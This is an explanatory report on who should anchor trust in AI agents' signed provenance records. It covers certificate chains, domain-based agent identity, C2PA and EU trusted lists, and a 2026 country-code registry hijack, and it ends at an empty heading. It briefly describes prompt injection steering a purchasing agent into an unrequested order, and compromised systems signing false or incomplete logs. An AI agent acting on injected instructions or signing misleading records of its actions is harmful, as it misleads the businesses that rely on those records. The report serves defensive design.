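# Who Should Anchor Trust in Provenance Claims Made by AI Agents

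## What AI agents' provenance claims are and what a trust root does

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks on someone's behalf by calling tools, online services or other agents. A provenance claim is a statement about where an output or action came from: which agent acted, under whose authority, with which model, and when. Deepfakes first made provenance a public concern, and the response focused mostly on pictures and video. Agents raise a different problem, which Wee (2026) describes in *Trust by design* as establishing what a system did and under whose authority. Checking an image cannot establish either.

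Developers usually put provenance claims into a signed evidence record, which some projects call a receipt. A company that runs every agent involved can rely on its own records, but this stops working when its agents deal with other companies. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, finds that the available controls then move beyond the deploying company's reach, toward shared rules and public infrastructure. That infrastructure includes trust roots. A trust root is a key that a verifier accepts without further proof and uses to establish trust in other keys.

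### A cloud renewal

*When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) starts with an ordinary purchase. A company authorizes its agent to renew a cloud service, and the agent sends an order to the provider. The company is the operator because it runs the agent and controls its software, keys and logs. The provider is the relying party because it must decide whether to act on a record that someone else produced.

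The provider sees an authenticated request and its effect on the provider's own systems, but not what the employee asked for, what limits the employee set, or whether something the agent read changed the task. The customer has the only log of the instruction. Suppose the employee asked for one more year, but the provider receives an order for three. The provider can honour the order, hold it, reverse it or dispute it, but the customer has most of the evidence for each choice.

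Li and Xia offer a test for when evidence must be verifiable outside the organisation that produced it. It applies to one specific statement and one specific relying party, and all three conditions must hold:

- The statement's validity depends on evidence or authority that more than one organisation controls.
- The relying party must be able to act without giving the producer sole control over both the claim and the proof.
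- Checking the statement, or settling a dispute about it, must remain possible after a revocation, an outage or a conflict between records.

The statement "this agent had authority to order this renewal" meets all the conditions. The customer has the employee's instruction, the provider has the order, and the customer might withdraw the agent's authority an hour later. The statement "this order complied with the customer's purchasing policy" does not meet them if only the customer needs to know, since the customer can check its own files. An outside auditor's check of the same files is a borderline case that depends on the purpose of the audit. When a statement meets the conditions, the parties need a shared way to check the evidence, but not necessarily a central authority or a public ledger, so the choice of trust roots stays open.

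### What an evidence record can claim

For the renewal, a full evidence record would carry five kinds of claim.

| Claim | What the record would contain | What the provider still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The customer's purchasing agent placed the order | Whether a copy of the agent, or a thief with its key, placed it |
| Delegated authority | A named employee allowed the agent to renew this service | Whether the employee agreed to these terms |
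| Model and prompt | The agent ran a given model version under given standing instructions | Whether that software really ran |
| Action | The agent ordered a three-year renewal | Whether it also did something that nobody recorded |
| Time | The agent signed at 10:02 | Whether the signer's clock was honest |

Identity is weaker for agents than for people. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and products, points out that anyone with an agent's software and keys can run hundreds of copies, all presenting the same credential.

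An agent's claim that it had authority to act is the claim most likely to look settled when it is not. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which an agent emails a document to a press address after a user clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The mail gateway has a record of the delivery, but the firm's authorisation server, the separate system that issues permissions, has no grant that covers it. The agent's own software recorded the click, and a September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, treats such confirmations as insufficient on their own. Zhao notes that the draft's minimum fields for an audit record include the action but not the details that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A renewal record with only those fields could include "renew" but omit "three years", the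 only point in dispute.

Claims about the model and prompt rest mostly on the operator's word. Developers describe their models in documents called model cards, but nothing in a model card shows that the software running is the model described. The main attempt to provide stronger evidence is hardware attestation, a report signed with a key built into a chip.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) distinguishes the timestamp a signer writes into a record from the time at which an outside service registers the record. The outside time proves only that the record existed by then, not when the event happened.

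### What a valid signature settles

A digital signature is a value that someone computes from a file with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the file makes the check fail. A valid signature is therefore evidence that the file comes from its stated issuer (authenticity) and that nobody has altered it since it was signed (integrity). Both properties depend on the private key staying private and the public key belonging to the stated issuer.

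Whether a record is complete, true or legally effective is a separate question from whether its signature verifies. If the record reads "employee authorised a three-year renewal" and the signature verifies, the provider knows that the holder of the agent's key signed those words, but the employee may have asked for one year. A web page that the agent consulted could have contained hidden instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. Otsuka and colleagues stress that the agent's credentials stay valid throughout such an attack. Li and Xia use the term "evidence laundering" for the general danger that a compromised system signs a false account and the valid signature makes it more credible.

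Zhao proves under a simple model that a log alone cannot support a claim of completeness, and better cryptography will not change this. For example, the claim might be that every order the agent placed in March had an approved grant. In one possible history, the agent placed two orders, both approved. In another, it also placed an unapproved order, which the customer's log omits. The log is identical in both histories, so any rule that reads only the log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, so a sound rule can never return it. Signing the log does not help, because the missing order has no entry to sign. A hash chain, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the entry before it, does not help either.

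Disproving the claim is much easier, since it takes only one order in the provider's books with no matching entry in a complete log of grants. But the proof assumes that independent record-keepers are accurate. The provider's books are independent of the customer, but they aren't neutral, because the provider is the seller in the renewal and has an interest in the longer contract.

This argument has some experimental support, though from a small sample. Zhao reports that Dai and colleagues, in a 2026 preprint titled *Hearsay*, planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an agent's surrounding software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28.

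Brömme proposes a simple measure for the same gap. Let N be the number of events that a policy or workflow requires the system to record, and M the number of those for which a validated record exists. Coverage is then C = M/N. If someone counts the expected events from the log itself, coverage will always appear full, because missing events are left out of both numbers. For orders, the provider's own count of incoming orders would be a better source for N.

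Legal effect comes from law, a contract or whoever decides the dispute, and it can remove some of these problems. If the two companies agree in advance that the customer must honour whatever its agent signs within a price limit, the provider no longer needs to know what the employee said. It only needs to be sure whose agent signed, so it relies even more on the key.

### How the provider checks a chain

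The provider cannot tell from a signature alone whose key made it, so it also needs a certificate, a signed statement that binds a name to a public key. A certificate authority (CA) is an organisation that issues certificates. It keeps its most important key, the root, offline and uses it to sign an intermediate certificate. The CA then uses the intermediate's key for everyday issuing. The provider also has a trust list, the set of roots that its software accepts.

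Suppose that the renewal order arrives with the evidence record, a certificate for the agent and a certificate for the intermediate. The provider's software then does the following:

1. It takes the public key from the agent's certificate and tests the signature on the evidence record.
2. It reads the name in the agent's certificate and compares it with the customer whose account the order would change. It tests the signature on that certificate with the intermediate's public key.
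3. It tests the signature on the intermediate's certificate with the root's public key. It also confirms that the intermediate has permission to issue certificates. Without this rule, any agent with a certificate could issue more of them, in any name it liked.
4. It checks that each certificate was within its dates and that the issuer had not cancelled it.
5. It looks for the root on the trust list. If the root is there, the chain passes. If not, the software rejects the record, however good the signatures are.

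The standard procedure, in section 6.1 of the 2008 internet standard RFC 5280, runs from the root downward, but the direction doesn't affect the result.

Only the trust-list lookup can distinguish an established authority's chain from a homemade one. A root normally signs its own certificate, so checking that signature proves only that someone holds the root's key. Anyone with a laptop can generate a root, an intermediate and a certificate that names its holder as any company's "purchasing agent", and every signature in the chain will verify. The established authority's chain passes the lookup because the list keeper put its root on the list. Browser and operating-system makers keep the best-known lists, through rules and staff known as root programs.

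Issuers and list keepers each have a way to withdraw trust. Revocation cancels a certificate or key before it expires, and normally the issuer does it. Distrust is a list keeper's decision to stop accepting a root, either for all certificates or for those issued after a set date. Revoking one certificate may be enough if a thief copies the agent's key. But a thief who copies a root key can issue a certificate for any name the root is allowed to vouch for, and the provider's software will accept it. Li and Xia write that "a compromised root cannot repair itself." The replacement has to reach verifiers by some other route, and someone has to review the decisions made in the meantime.

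Li and Xia argue that a verifier should check whether a certificate was valid when the event happened, as well as whether it is valid today. If the customer revokes the agent's key at 11:00, an order the agent signed at 10:02 may still be valid. But someone who has stolen the key can sign an order at noon and date it 10:02, so some designs rely on the time at which a public log received the record.

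### Who signs the record

The operator, a gateway that the operator controls, or the service that received the agent's call can sign an evidence record. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) compares the existing receipt projects by who signs the record. Figuera designed one of them, Sello, and argues for its approach, but the comparison is useful whether or not one accepts the argument.

In Agent Receipts and the Agent Passport System, the agent or the platform that runs it signs the claims. This arrangement is the simplest, because no other company has to cooperate, but it is also the weakest against a dishonest or compromised operator. *PCM* (2026), a design for messages between agents, points out that an agent signing results with its own key can mark them in any way. *CATP* (2026), which produces signed receipts for authorisation decisions, concedes that a receipt cannot independently prove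 that the machine that made it is honest.

Other projects move the key out of the agent and into a checkpoint that its traffic passes through. Pipelock runs a separate signing process beside the agent. AgentROA signs at the gateway where traffic leaves the operator's network. If prompt injection takes over the purchasing agent, the gateway can still record that the agent sent an order for three years. But the customer owns the gateway, and a customer that wants to escape the contract can rewrite the gateway's records or switch it off.

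In Sello, the receiving service signs what it observed. Signet, an older project, lets the server co-sign its response. An operator cannot forge such a receipt without the service's key. In the renewal, though, the receiving service is the provider itself. Its receipt would prove to the customer or a court that the provider attests to receiving a three-year order at a certain time, but the provider already knows what it received. The provider lacks evidence of the employee's instruction, and no receipt created at the provider's end can supply it. Receiver signatures are much better suited to a company monitoring its own agent than to a supplier deciding whether to believe an order.

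Changing who signs also doesn't solve the key problem, because whoever checks a receipt from the provider must still know that the key belongs to the provider. Sello's first version uses a file that lists services and their keys, signed by a "trust root operator", and Figuera calls the file a stopgap. Signet uses a list that someone edits by hand. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal proposal, would have a national registry hold the public keys for companies that act through AI agents, which would make the registry the root. These designs differ on who should sign, but all of them depend on a list of keys that some person or institution compiled.

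### What agent protocols verify today

Much current practice does not use signed records. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes people sharing their own passwords and long-lived API keys (secret strings that give access to an online service) with agents. An API key does not prove identity, since anyone who obtains it can use it. Otsuka and colleagues cite an industry survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. A provider that receives a renewal order made with one of these passwords or keys cannot tell whether the agent, the employee or a thief sent it.

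Better tools exist, and NIST advises building on them. SPIFFE, a standard for identifying running software, issues short-lived certificates after checking properties of the requesting program, such as which container image it runs from. OAuth 2.0 lets a user grant an application limited access through a token, and the receiving service can verify the token and its scope. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and the IETF's related WIMSE work as ready for production, but only for identity. They rate OAuth as partial because it handles one step of delegation well but has no standard way to trace authority through a chain of agents.

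Protocols made for agents verify little about the agents themselves. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, added OAuth support but leaves identity out of its scope. In Agent2Agent (A2A), Google's protocol for communication between agents, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file with its name, address, skills and login requirements. The publisher may sign the card so that callers can detect changes to it, but the contents are self-declared, and no third party confirms who operates the agent, which model it runs or whether it behaves as described. Otsuka and colleagues describe the field as authenticating the container (a token, certificate or card) but not the content (the model, its instructions and what it is about to do).

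Their survey dates from April 2026 and is partly out of date. At that time, the IETF draft on agent identity, AIMS, was one group's submission with an empty security section, but a working group had adopted it by September. The gap in verifying agents' identities across companies remains. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a paper from November, examines seven widely used agent frameworks and protocols, including MCP and OpenAI's and Google's toolkits, and finds that none gives an agent an identity that another organisation can verify. People don't notice this within a single deployment, because every agent there is trusted by default.

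Even SPIFFE is not enough on its own for the provider to accept the customer's renewal order. The customer's internal authority can properly issue the agent a certificate, but the provider's software will reject it unless the provider has accepted that authority's root. Otsuka and colleagues report that the receiving service typically has no prior basis to trust the other side's issuer.

Before the provider can weigh what the employee said, someone has to decide which roots its software should accept. Someone also has to audit the organisations that hold those roots, and someone needs the power to remove any that fail. It is not obvious whether all providers should share one list of accepted roots or each keep their own.

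## The case for domain names and existing certificate authorities

One proposal is to reuse the system that secures websites. Almost every company has a domain name, such as customer.example, that its business partners know from emails and invoices. Certificate authorities (CAs) already check who controls a domain before they issue a website certificate for it, and billions of phones and computers already store the CAs' root certificates. If companies identified their agents by domain, a provider could check a stranger's agent without either side joining a new scheme.

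The most prominent advocates of relying on domain names and existing certificate authorities (CAs) would profit from it. DigiCert is a large CA that sells identity products for agents. Its white paper *The New Trust Architecture for AI* (2026) calls certificates and the Domain Name System (DNS) the "natural foundation for securing AI" after three decades of use. GoDaddy sells domains and runs its own CA, and its *Building trust at internet scale* describes a registry meant to make registering an agent as simple as registering a domain.

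The argument has merit whoever makes it, because software can check control of a domain in seconds, without anyone reviewing company documents. The Domain Name System (DNS) maps names to network addresses and holds short text records that only a domain's owner should be able to change. As Google explains, a certificate authority can give the applicant a random value to publish in such a record, then check that it appears there.

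CAs have also had years to strengthen this check. Since March 2025 they have had to repeat it from several network locations, which Google describes as an effective defence against attackers who divert internet traffic. According to Red Sift's *ACME CAA Extensions RFC 8657*, since March 2026 they have also had to verify DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures on DNS records, for domains that use it. A new authority for agents would have to build equivalent defences.

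### How a gateway verifies an agent

DigiCert models its design on DMARC, an email standard that lets a domain's owner publish a DNS record asking mail servers to reject messages that fail verification. In DigiCert's version, the record covers agents and the server is a gateway, a checkpoint that agents must pass to reach a company's systems. The white paper has this example for ibm.com:

`v=AGENTDMARC; ca=digicert.com; scopes=read:*,write:jira; p=reject`

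Under this policy, the company's agents must hold credentials from DigiCert. They may read anything but write only to Jira, a task-tracking product, and gateways should turn away any agent that fails the check. For the cloud renewal, a check of this kind would work as follows:

1. The customer asks a CA for a certificate for its purchasing agent. The CA checks that the customer controls customer.example.
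2. The CA issues a certificate that binds the agent's public key to a name under that domain.
3. The customer publishes a policy record in DNS with the name of its CA and the actions its agents may take.
4. The agent connects to the provider's gateway, presents its certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
5. The gateway follows the certificate's chain up to a root on its trust list.
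6. The gateway looks up the policy record. It confirms that the right CA issued the certificate and that placing orders is within the agent's scope.
7. The gateway compares the domain with the one on the customer's account, then admits the agent or ends the session.

The policy lookup closes a known gap in the web's system, where any CA on the trust list can normally issue a certificate for any domain. An attacker who tricks a careless CA into issuing a certificate for customer.example would still fail at step 6 if the customer's record named a different CA.

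DigiCert adds a signed document called an AI Agent Passport for more detailed permissions. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* says the passport can list the systems an agent may reach, the operations it may perform and the person accountable for it. The white paper also calls DNS the only universal control point, arguing that every agent action starts with a DNS query. This is overstated, because software can connect to a numeric address directly or reuse one it looked up earlier. The overstatement matters little for the renewal, where the provider's own gateway makes the query.

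### Agent Name Service and related designs

GoDaddy's Agent Name Service (ANS) gives each version of an agent its own name and certificate. The Internet-Draft *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) sets out the protocol. The lead author works at GoDaddy, and the others are from Cisco, the security organisation OWASP and the company DistributedApps.ai. The draft is an individual submission, which anyone can make, and the IETF has not endorsed it.

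An agent's name in ANS combines a version number with a domain, as in `ans://v1.0.0.sentiment-analyzer.example.com`. A registration authority checks that the applicant controls the domain and arranges two certificates, one from a public CA for the agent's web address and one from a private CA for the versioned name. It then records the registration in a transparency log, a public record whose structure lets outsiders detect removed or altered entries. GoDaddy publishes four DNS records per agent, including a fingerprint of a certificate and a link to the log entry.

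A client can choose how much of this to check. At the Bronze level, it checks only certificates. Silver adds DANE, a standard for publishing certificate fingerprints in DNS, which lets the client detect a certificate that the domain's owner did not choose. At the Gold level, the client also checks the log.

Any change to the agent's software requires a new version and a new identity certificate. According to GoDaddy's description of its registry, the old certificate is revoked immediately. An agent whose software changes weekly would therefore leave many records signed with revoked certificates, and a provider that checked only a certificate's current status would reject genuine orders from the week before.

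Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Trust Discovery Architecture for the Internet of Agents*, add a layer above the registries. Most of the team works at the China Internet Network Information Center, which runs the .cn domain, so they too have an interest in domain-based designs. A body called the Agent Root approves registries, and each registry adds its own suffix to the names of the agents it admits. If $I_a$ is the agent's existing identifier and $S_r$ the registry's suffix, the full name is

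$$F_a = \text{Normalize}(I_a).S_r$$

where "Normalize" puts the identifier into a form that DNS accepts. An agent from abc.com registered under the suffix atiagent.cn becomes abc.com.atiagent.cn. The identifier doesn't have to be a domain, so the scheme also has room for agents that have only a platform's account number or a public key. The price is that abc.com's agent now depends on whoever runs atiagent.cn, and on .cn above it.

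The team's prototype took 58 milliseconds on average to register an agent and 25 to find one, and it handled more than 19,000 registrations a second. Those figures suggest that speed would not be an obstacle, but they don't measure how well the registries would keep out impostors.

Web Bot Auth, an IETF working group, has a lighter design, which grew out of websites' need to tell genuine crawlers and agents from impostors. The agent signs each web request and includes the address of a key directory, a file of public keys on its operator's domain. The receiving site fetches the file over an encrypted connection and checks the signature. The agent's key needs no certificate because the operator's ordinary website certificate protects the file. This works well for deciding whether to admit a request, but less well for a dispute a year later, when the operator may have replaced the file and the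 provider must show which keys the file listed on the day of the order.

### What domain control leaves open

In the renewal, a successful check shows that the order came from an agent with a valid credential for customer.example, so the provider can rule out a stranger with a self-issued certificate. The provider still doesn't know whether the employee asked for one year or three. A scope such as "may place orders" covers both, and even a passport with a spending limit contains the customer's standing policy, which the customer wrote before the employee made the request.

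Supporters can fairly reply that the domain is enough when a contract already binds the customer to whatever its agents sign. Without one, the provider needs other evidence of the employee's instruction.

Controlling a domain also doesn't prove that an agent belongs to a particular company. Courtney and colleagues describe a payment agent that is instructed to wire $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a look-alike domain and obtained a valid certificate for it. The most common type of certificate shows only that the holder controls the domain, so the payment agent cannot tell the impostor from the supplier. The draft's remedies are optional. An operator can buy a certificate for which the CA has also checked the organisation, or attach a Legal Entity Identifier, a code that identifies a company whatever domain it uses. The problem is worst at first contact,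 because a provider that has billed customer.example for years can detect a look-alike by comparing the agent's domain with the one on file.

Domain names and certificates are even less able to establish that an agent behaves well. Courtney and colleagues limit their protocol to identifying agents, and leave governance to auditors and behaviour to reputation services. They also describe a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires a new registration for such a change, but relies on the supplier to report it. The log proves only which version the supplier declared, so a supplier can hide a change by continuing to declare the old version.

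### The hijack of three country-code domains

A harder objection is that every domain depends on the registry that runs its top-level domain, such as .com. The registry controls which servers answer for each name under that top-level domain, so anyone who takes over the registry can pass a CA's check for any of those names.

In September 2026 attackers hijacked the registries for .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (October 6, 2026) reports that the attackers changed authoritative DNS records, which other servers rely on for the final answer, and obtained certificates for several Google domains and for other organisations. Google had no reason to think the CAs had done anything wrong. The CAs had checked DNS records that the attackers controlled. Arntz (2026), in *Attackers hijack country-code domains to impersonate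 Google and other services*, points out that the resulting certificates are genuine. An attacker who can also redirect a victim's traffic could impersonate the real service convincingly.

Google didn't name the domains. The next day a reporter searched the public certificate logs for a small set of Google and YouTube names and found 12 certificates covering seven domains, including google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as. The Hacker News' *Attackers Hijack .gh, .sl, and .as Registries to Obtain Certificates* (2026) lists when each certificate entered the logs and when its issuer revoked it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit CA that issues free certificates automatically, issued all but one of the 12.

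| Top-level domain | Certificates found | Issuer | First logged | Revoked | Approximate time before revocation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gh | 2 | Let's Encrypt | September 22 | September 26 | 3.6 days |
| .sl | 1 | ZeroSSL | September 25 | September 26 | 1.4 days |
| .sl | 5 | Let's Encrypt | September 25 | October 1 | 6.6 days |
| .as | 4 | Let's Encrypt | September 27 | October 1 | 4.6 days |

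The German newsletter Domain Brief did its own analysis of the logs, and its *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* gives the same dates. CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates* reports a higher total of 32 certificates across all the affected organisations, which the news site iTnews counted by comparing the logs with Chrome's blocklist. Nobody had independently reproduced that count. Most of the certificates in each hijack were issued within about 90 minutes, so an owner who checked the logs once a day would have been too late to interrupt it.

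The response was uneven. ZeroSSL and Let's Encrypt each issued a certificate for google.com.sl, and both appeared in the logs in the same minute. ZeroSSL revoked its certificate the next day, while the one from Let's Encrypt stayed valid for five more days. The attackers obtained their first .as certificate about a day after Let's Encrypt revoked the two .gh certificates. Google dates its discovery to the week before its post, after the first revocations, so someone else or another team at Google probably raised the alarm first.

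Once Google knew, it blocked the fake certificates for its own domains in Chrome and worked with the CAs to revoke them. It then used the logs to find other victims, including well-known global brands, blocked the fake certificates for their domains and contacted the organisations where it could. The fakes in Google's own name were easier for it to spot. In the records The Hacker News reviewed, every other certificate for google.com.gh, google.sl and google.as came from Google's own CA, so one from Let's Encrypt stood out. A company that normally uses Let's Encrypt would have had to notice an extra certificate from its usual issuer.

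Google also warned that it might not have found every affected domain, and that Chrome's blocks do not reliably protect people using other software. An agent gateway is such software, so it would have accepted the certificates until the CAs revoked them, and afterwards too if it didn't check for revocation. Google's post leaves open whether anyone used the certificates to impersonate a site, how the attackers got in and whether the registries have since secured their systems.

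An attacker may still be able to get certificates after the owner recovers the domain, because a CA may reuse a completed domain check. The Hacker News gives the limit for reuse as 200 days, falling to 100 in March 2027 and 10 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt limits reuse to 30 days and plans to cut this to seven hours by 2028. A domain's owner can block such reuse with a CAA record, a DNS entry that restricts which CAs may issue certificates for the domain, but the record doesn't help during the hijack because the attacker can delete it. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Attackers Hijack Three ccTLDs to Obtain Google Certificates* that Google recommends tying the record to the owner's account at the CA. Google also advises companies to watch the logs for every domain they own, including parked and regional ones.

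For agents, the consequences would be worse than a false certificate. The DANE fingerprints and the policy record that is supposed to catch a certificate from the wrong CA are also in DNS, so a hijacker could rewrite them too. In Web Bot Auth, the hijacker could put up a new key directory and get a website certificate to protect it. All these checks depend on the registry, so a gateway that makes them has less independent evidence than it appears to have.

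Another weakness of ANS is that the draft requires the registration authority to revoke an active agent's registration when a new operator registers an agent on the same domain. The rule is meant for domains that change hands legitimately, but applied literally, it would let a hijacker who passed the domain check cancel the real company's registration. The log would preserve evidence of the switch, but someone would have to check the log to notice it.

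DNSSEC is the usual reply, and it has worked against a narrower attack. In April 2026 an attacker changed the nameservers of eth.limo, a web service for cryptocurrency users. *Work at the CA/Browser Forum (DNSSEC Ballot SC-085v2) Directly Mitigating an Attack* describes how DNS servers that checked signatures rejected the false records, because the attacker didn't have eth.limo's signing key. Servers that didn't check signatures passed the false records on. But a domain's parent publishes the fingerprint of the domain's signing key, so an attacker with full control of a registry could replace the fingerprint too. Nobody has published how the attackers got into the three registries, so it isn't clear whether DNSSEC would have stopped them.

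Ristić reports in *ACME CAA Extensions to Become Mandatory* that from March 2027 all CAs will have to support the account restriction that Google recommends. Combined with DNSSEC, this should make it much harder to get a certificate by hijacking a single domain. A provider's best defence against a captured registry may be to keep the public key from a customer's earlier orders and hold any order signed with a new key until someone at the customer confirms the change by phone.

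### Why agents may need separate roots

The case for existing CAs relies heavily on the roots that devices already carry, but agents may not be able to use them. A certificate lists its permitted uses. A website certificate lets a server prove its identity to a visitor. In the renewal, the agent is the visitor because it calls the provider, so it needs a certificate for client authentication. Many public certificates used to allow both server and client authentication.

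Browser makers are now restricting the web's root certificates to website authentication. According to Com Laude's *Important SSL Certificate Changes Coming to Chrome in 2026*, Chrome would require new public certificates to be for servers only from June 15, 2026, while older ones would remain valid until they expire. A web server certificate doesn't cover signing an evidence record, which is a different use.

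ANS already works around this by using private CAs for its identity certificates. Public CAs can't issue certificates for the `ans://` names these contain, so the client's software has to install the private CA's root. The existing roots still secure the connection to the agent's web address, but they don't verify the agent's versioned identity. Existing CAs could run the private roots, and their trained staff and tested domain checks would be a real advantage, but the argument that their roots are already on billions of devices no longer applies.

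Separate roots could also lose the public logging that exposed the September certificates. Feisty Duck's *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication* notes that the web's certificate system requires logging, but that logging isn't part of any wider standard. If new internet-wide roots appear without it, criminals will seek certificates there, and domain owners won't be able to see those certificates. ANS avoids this by requiring its own log, but a rival scheme could leave one out.

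Someone must also decide which private roots to trust. At first, ANS client software would install the root used by a single registration authority. Once there are several authorities, the software would download the roots of all "compliant" ones from a Federation Registry. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the Agent Root keeps the catalogue of approved registries and announces when one is no longer trustworthy. Although both designs build on domain names and existing CAs, they still need a new body to maintain a list of trusted parties.

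## The case for a dedicated list of approved issuers

If agents need a new trust list anyway, the body that keeps it could ask for more than proof that an issuer controls its domain. The reliability of a provenance claim also depends on the software that produced it. A company can control its domain and still run software that omits important fields from its records or stores its signing key in an unprotected file.

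Supporters of a dedicated list want one body to write rules for provenance software and check products against them. To be listed, a certificate authority (CA) would have to agree to issue certificates only to products that pass. Relying parties' software would reject certificates from any other CA. The body could therefore exclude products that fail, whereas the writers of an ordinary technical standard can't stop anyone from implementing it badly.

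The fullest working example is the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose standard, Content Credentials, attaches a signed history to photos, videos, audio and documents. The group published the standard before adding enforcement. Scott Perry, who helped design the enforcement program, described the problem in a talk that Trust over IP's *EGWG 2025-05-15* (2025) summarises: "you can't control the use of the specification."

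C2PA built its own list of approved issuers instead of using the root certificates that browsers trust or Adobe's list for signed PDFs. In a response to its critics, C2PA (2025) explains that it did so because content provenance is a different problem from website security, and only trusted parties should be able to issue provenance credentials.

### How C2PA approves products and issuers

The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* describes the rules for three kinds of participants. Generator products, such as cameras and image editors, create and sign Content Credentials. Validator products check them. CAs issue the signing certificates. C2PA publishes the results in three lists:

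- The trust list contains the root and intermediate certificates of approved CAs.
- The conforming products list names each approved generator and validator. According to Perry and Scouten (2025), in *C2PA & CAWG*, an entry includes the file types that the product handles and the highest assurance level it can reach.
- The time-stamping list covers services that attest when a signature existed, so that a record can outlive its certificate.

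The lists share a certificate policy, which sets requirements for the CAs and for the products that use their certificates. Since July 2025, these certificates have had their own permitted use, so a company cannot sign Content Credentials with its website's certificate.

SSL.com's *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program* describes the steps for submitting a generator product. SSL.com is a listed CA and sells the certificates.

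1. The company sends C2PA an expression of interest and signs a legal agreement.
2. It shows that its product follows the specification. It also describes how the product creates and stores keys and prevents unauthorised signing.
3. C2PA approves the product and issues a conformance letter.
4. The company takes the letter to a listed CA, along with the public key it wants certified.
5. The CA checks the company's registration and the product, then issues the certificate.

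The certificate includes an assurance level, which indicates how confident a relying party can be that the product's signed claims reflect its intended behaviour. Level 2 requires keys stored in protected hardware and evidence of the product's security when the certificate is issued. An individual copy of a product may receive a lower level than the product's maximum. For example, an editing app approved for Level 2 might get only Level 1 on an old phone that lacks the right chip.

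C2PA itself says that a valid credential is no judgement on whether the recorded history is true.

### Who checks the applicants

When the program launched in June 2025, companies vouched for their own products because, as Perry put it, "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Auditing was complicated, and C2PA wanted to start quickly. In their November 2025 slides, Perry and Scouten promised independent attestation and four assurance levels for the program's next version, which they dated "2Q2026?".

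The Content Authenticity Initiative still describes two levels. Applicants now supply diagrams and documents, and the program's staff resolve any questions with them. This requires more than a signed form, but the applicant still chooses the evidence. The CA's checks add some independent verification, especially at Level 2, where C2PA's *FAQs* list hardware attestation as an example of what a product may have to present.

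The published steps do not include testing by an outside laboratory. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the program to those for Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, but the Wi-Fi program has authorised test laboratories. For now, being on C2PA's product list is better evidence that a company has described a sound design and accepted legal obligations than that its product works as described.

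C2PA also had to replace an earlier list. During the standard's first years, an interim trust list determined which signers its public checking tool, Verify, recognised. C2PA froze that list on January 1, 2026. It accepts no new entries, but existing certificates work until they expire, and content signed while they were valid still passes under the old rules. Validators may consult both the old and new lists if they show users which one applied.

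The transition has been awkward. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* reports that Verify still used the interim list after the freeze. Taken literally, this means C2PA's own tool would fail to recognise a product that had passed the new program and had a certificate only from the new list. An agent scheme that began with an informal list would face the same problem, because old records and old software remain in use after the rules change.

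### The European Union's trusted lists

The European Union's version has legal force. Under its 2014 regulation on electronic identification and trust services, known as eIDAS, each member state publishes a trusted list of "qualified" providers, who issue certificates for electronic signatures and seals, or provide time stamps and related services. Signatures are for individuals and seals are for organisations, so a company's agent would more naturally use a seal.

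A provider joins a list in four steps:

1. It pays an accredited assessment body to audit it against the regulation.
2. It sends the audit report to the supervisory body in its own country, such as Germany's Federal Network Agency.
3. The supervisor checks the report and decides whether to grant qualified status, normally within three months.
4. The member state adds the service to its national list, which it signs and publishes in a form that software can read. Only then may the provider offer the service as qualified.

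The provider must pay for a new audit at least every 24 months. The supervisor can order an extra audit at any time and can withdraw the provider's qualified status. The European Commission publishes a signed list of the national lists, so software can start from one file and find every qualified provider in the EU.

These arrangements separate jobs that C2PA combines. One organisation audits the provider, another decides on its status, and a court can review the decision. They also have legal effects that a private coalition cannot create. EU law presumes that data under a qualified seal is unaltered and came from the stated organisation. If a qualified provider breaches its duties and someone suffers a loss, the provider must prove it was not at fault.

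This would greatly strengthen the cloud provider's position in a dispute over who sent the renewal order, but it would help little in a dispute over what the employee asked for. Supervisors examine the company that issues the certificate, not the agent that uses it.

Mutual recognition is the system's main attraction. A qualified certificate from one member state counts in all of them, but this also means that a lenient supervisor in one country exposes the other 26 to risk. Article 45 of the regulation, which extends this recognition to website certificates, led to a long dispute with browser makers.

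### What governments have proposed for agents

Government plans for agents' own identities are at an earlier stage. In August 2026 Doug Cossa, chief information officer of the US intelligence community, called for a "common identity system" that would cover agents as well as people and devices. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports Cossa's view that decisions about what an agent may do should be based on its identity. US agencies did not yet share such a system, and Cossa's office planned to start pilots that autumn. The plan concerns agents inside government, so it wouldn't help a cloud provider check a customer's agent.

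The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for a European Business Wallet would give companies an official digital identity for signing and sealing documents and exchanging them with authorities and other companies. If an agent acted under such an identity, the provider would know which company to hold responsible, but not whether that company had authorised the order.

China already licenses CAs that issue certificates for electronic signatures. OpenAgenet, an open-source project from a researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, an institute under the industry ministry, provides a detailed design for agents.

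### OpenAgenet's single root

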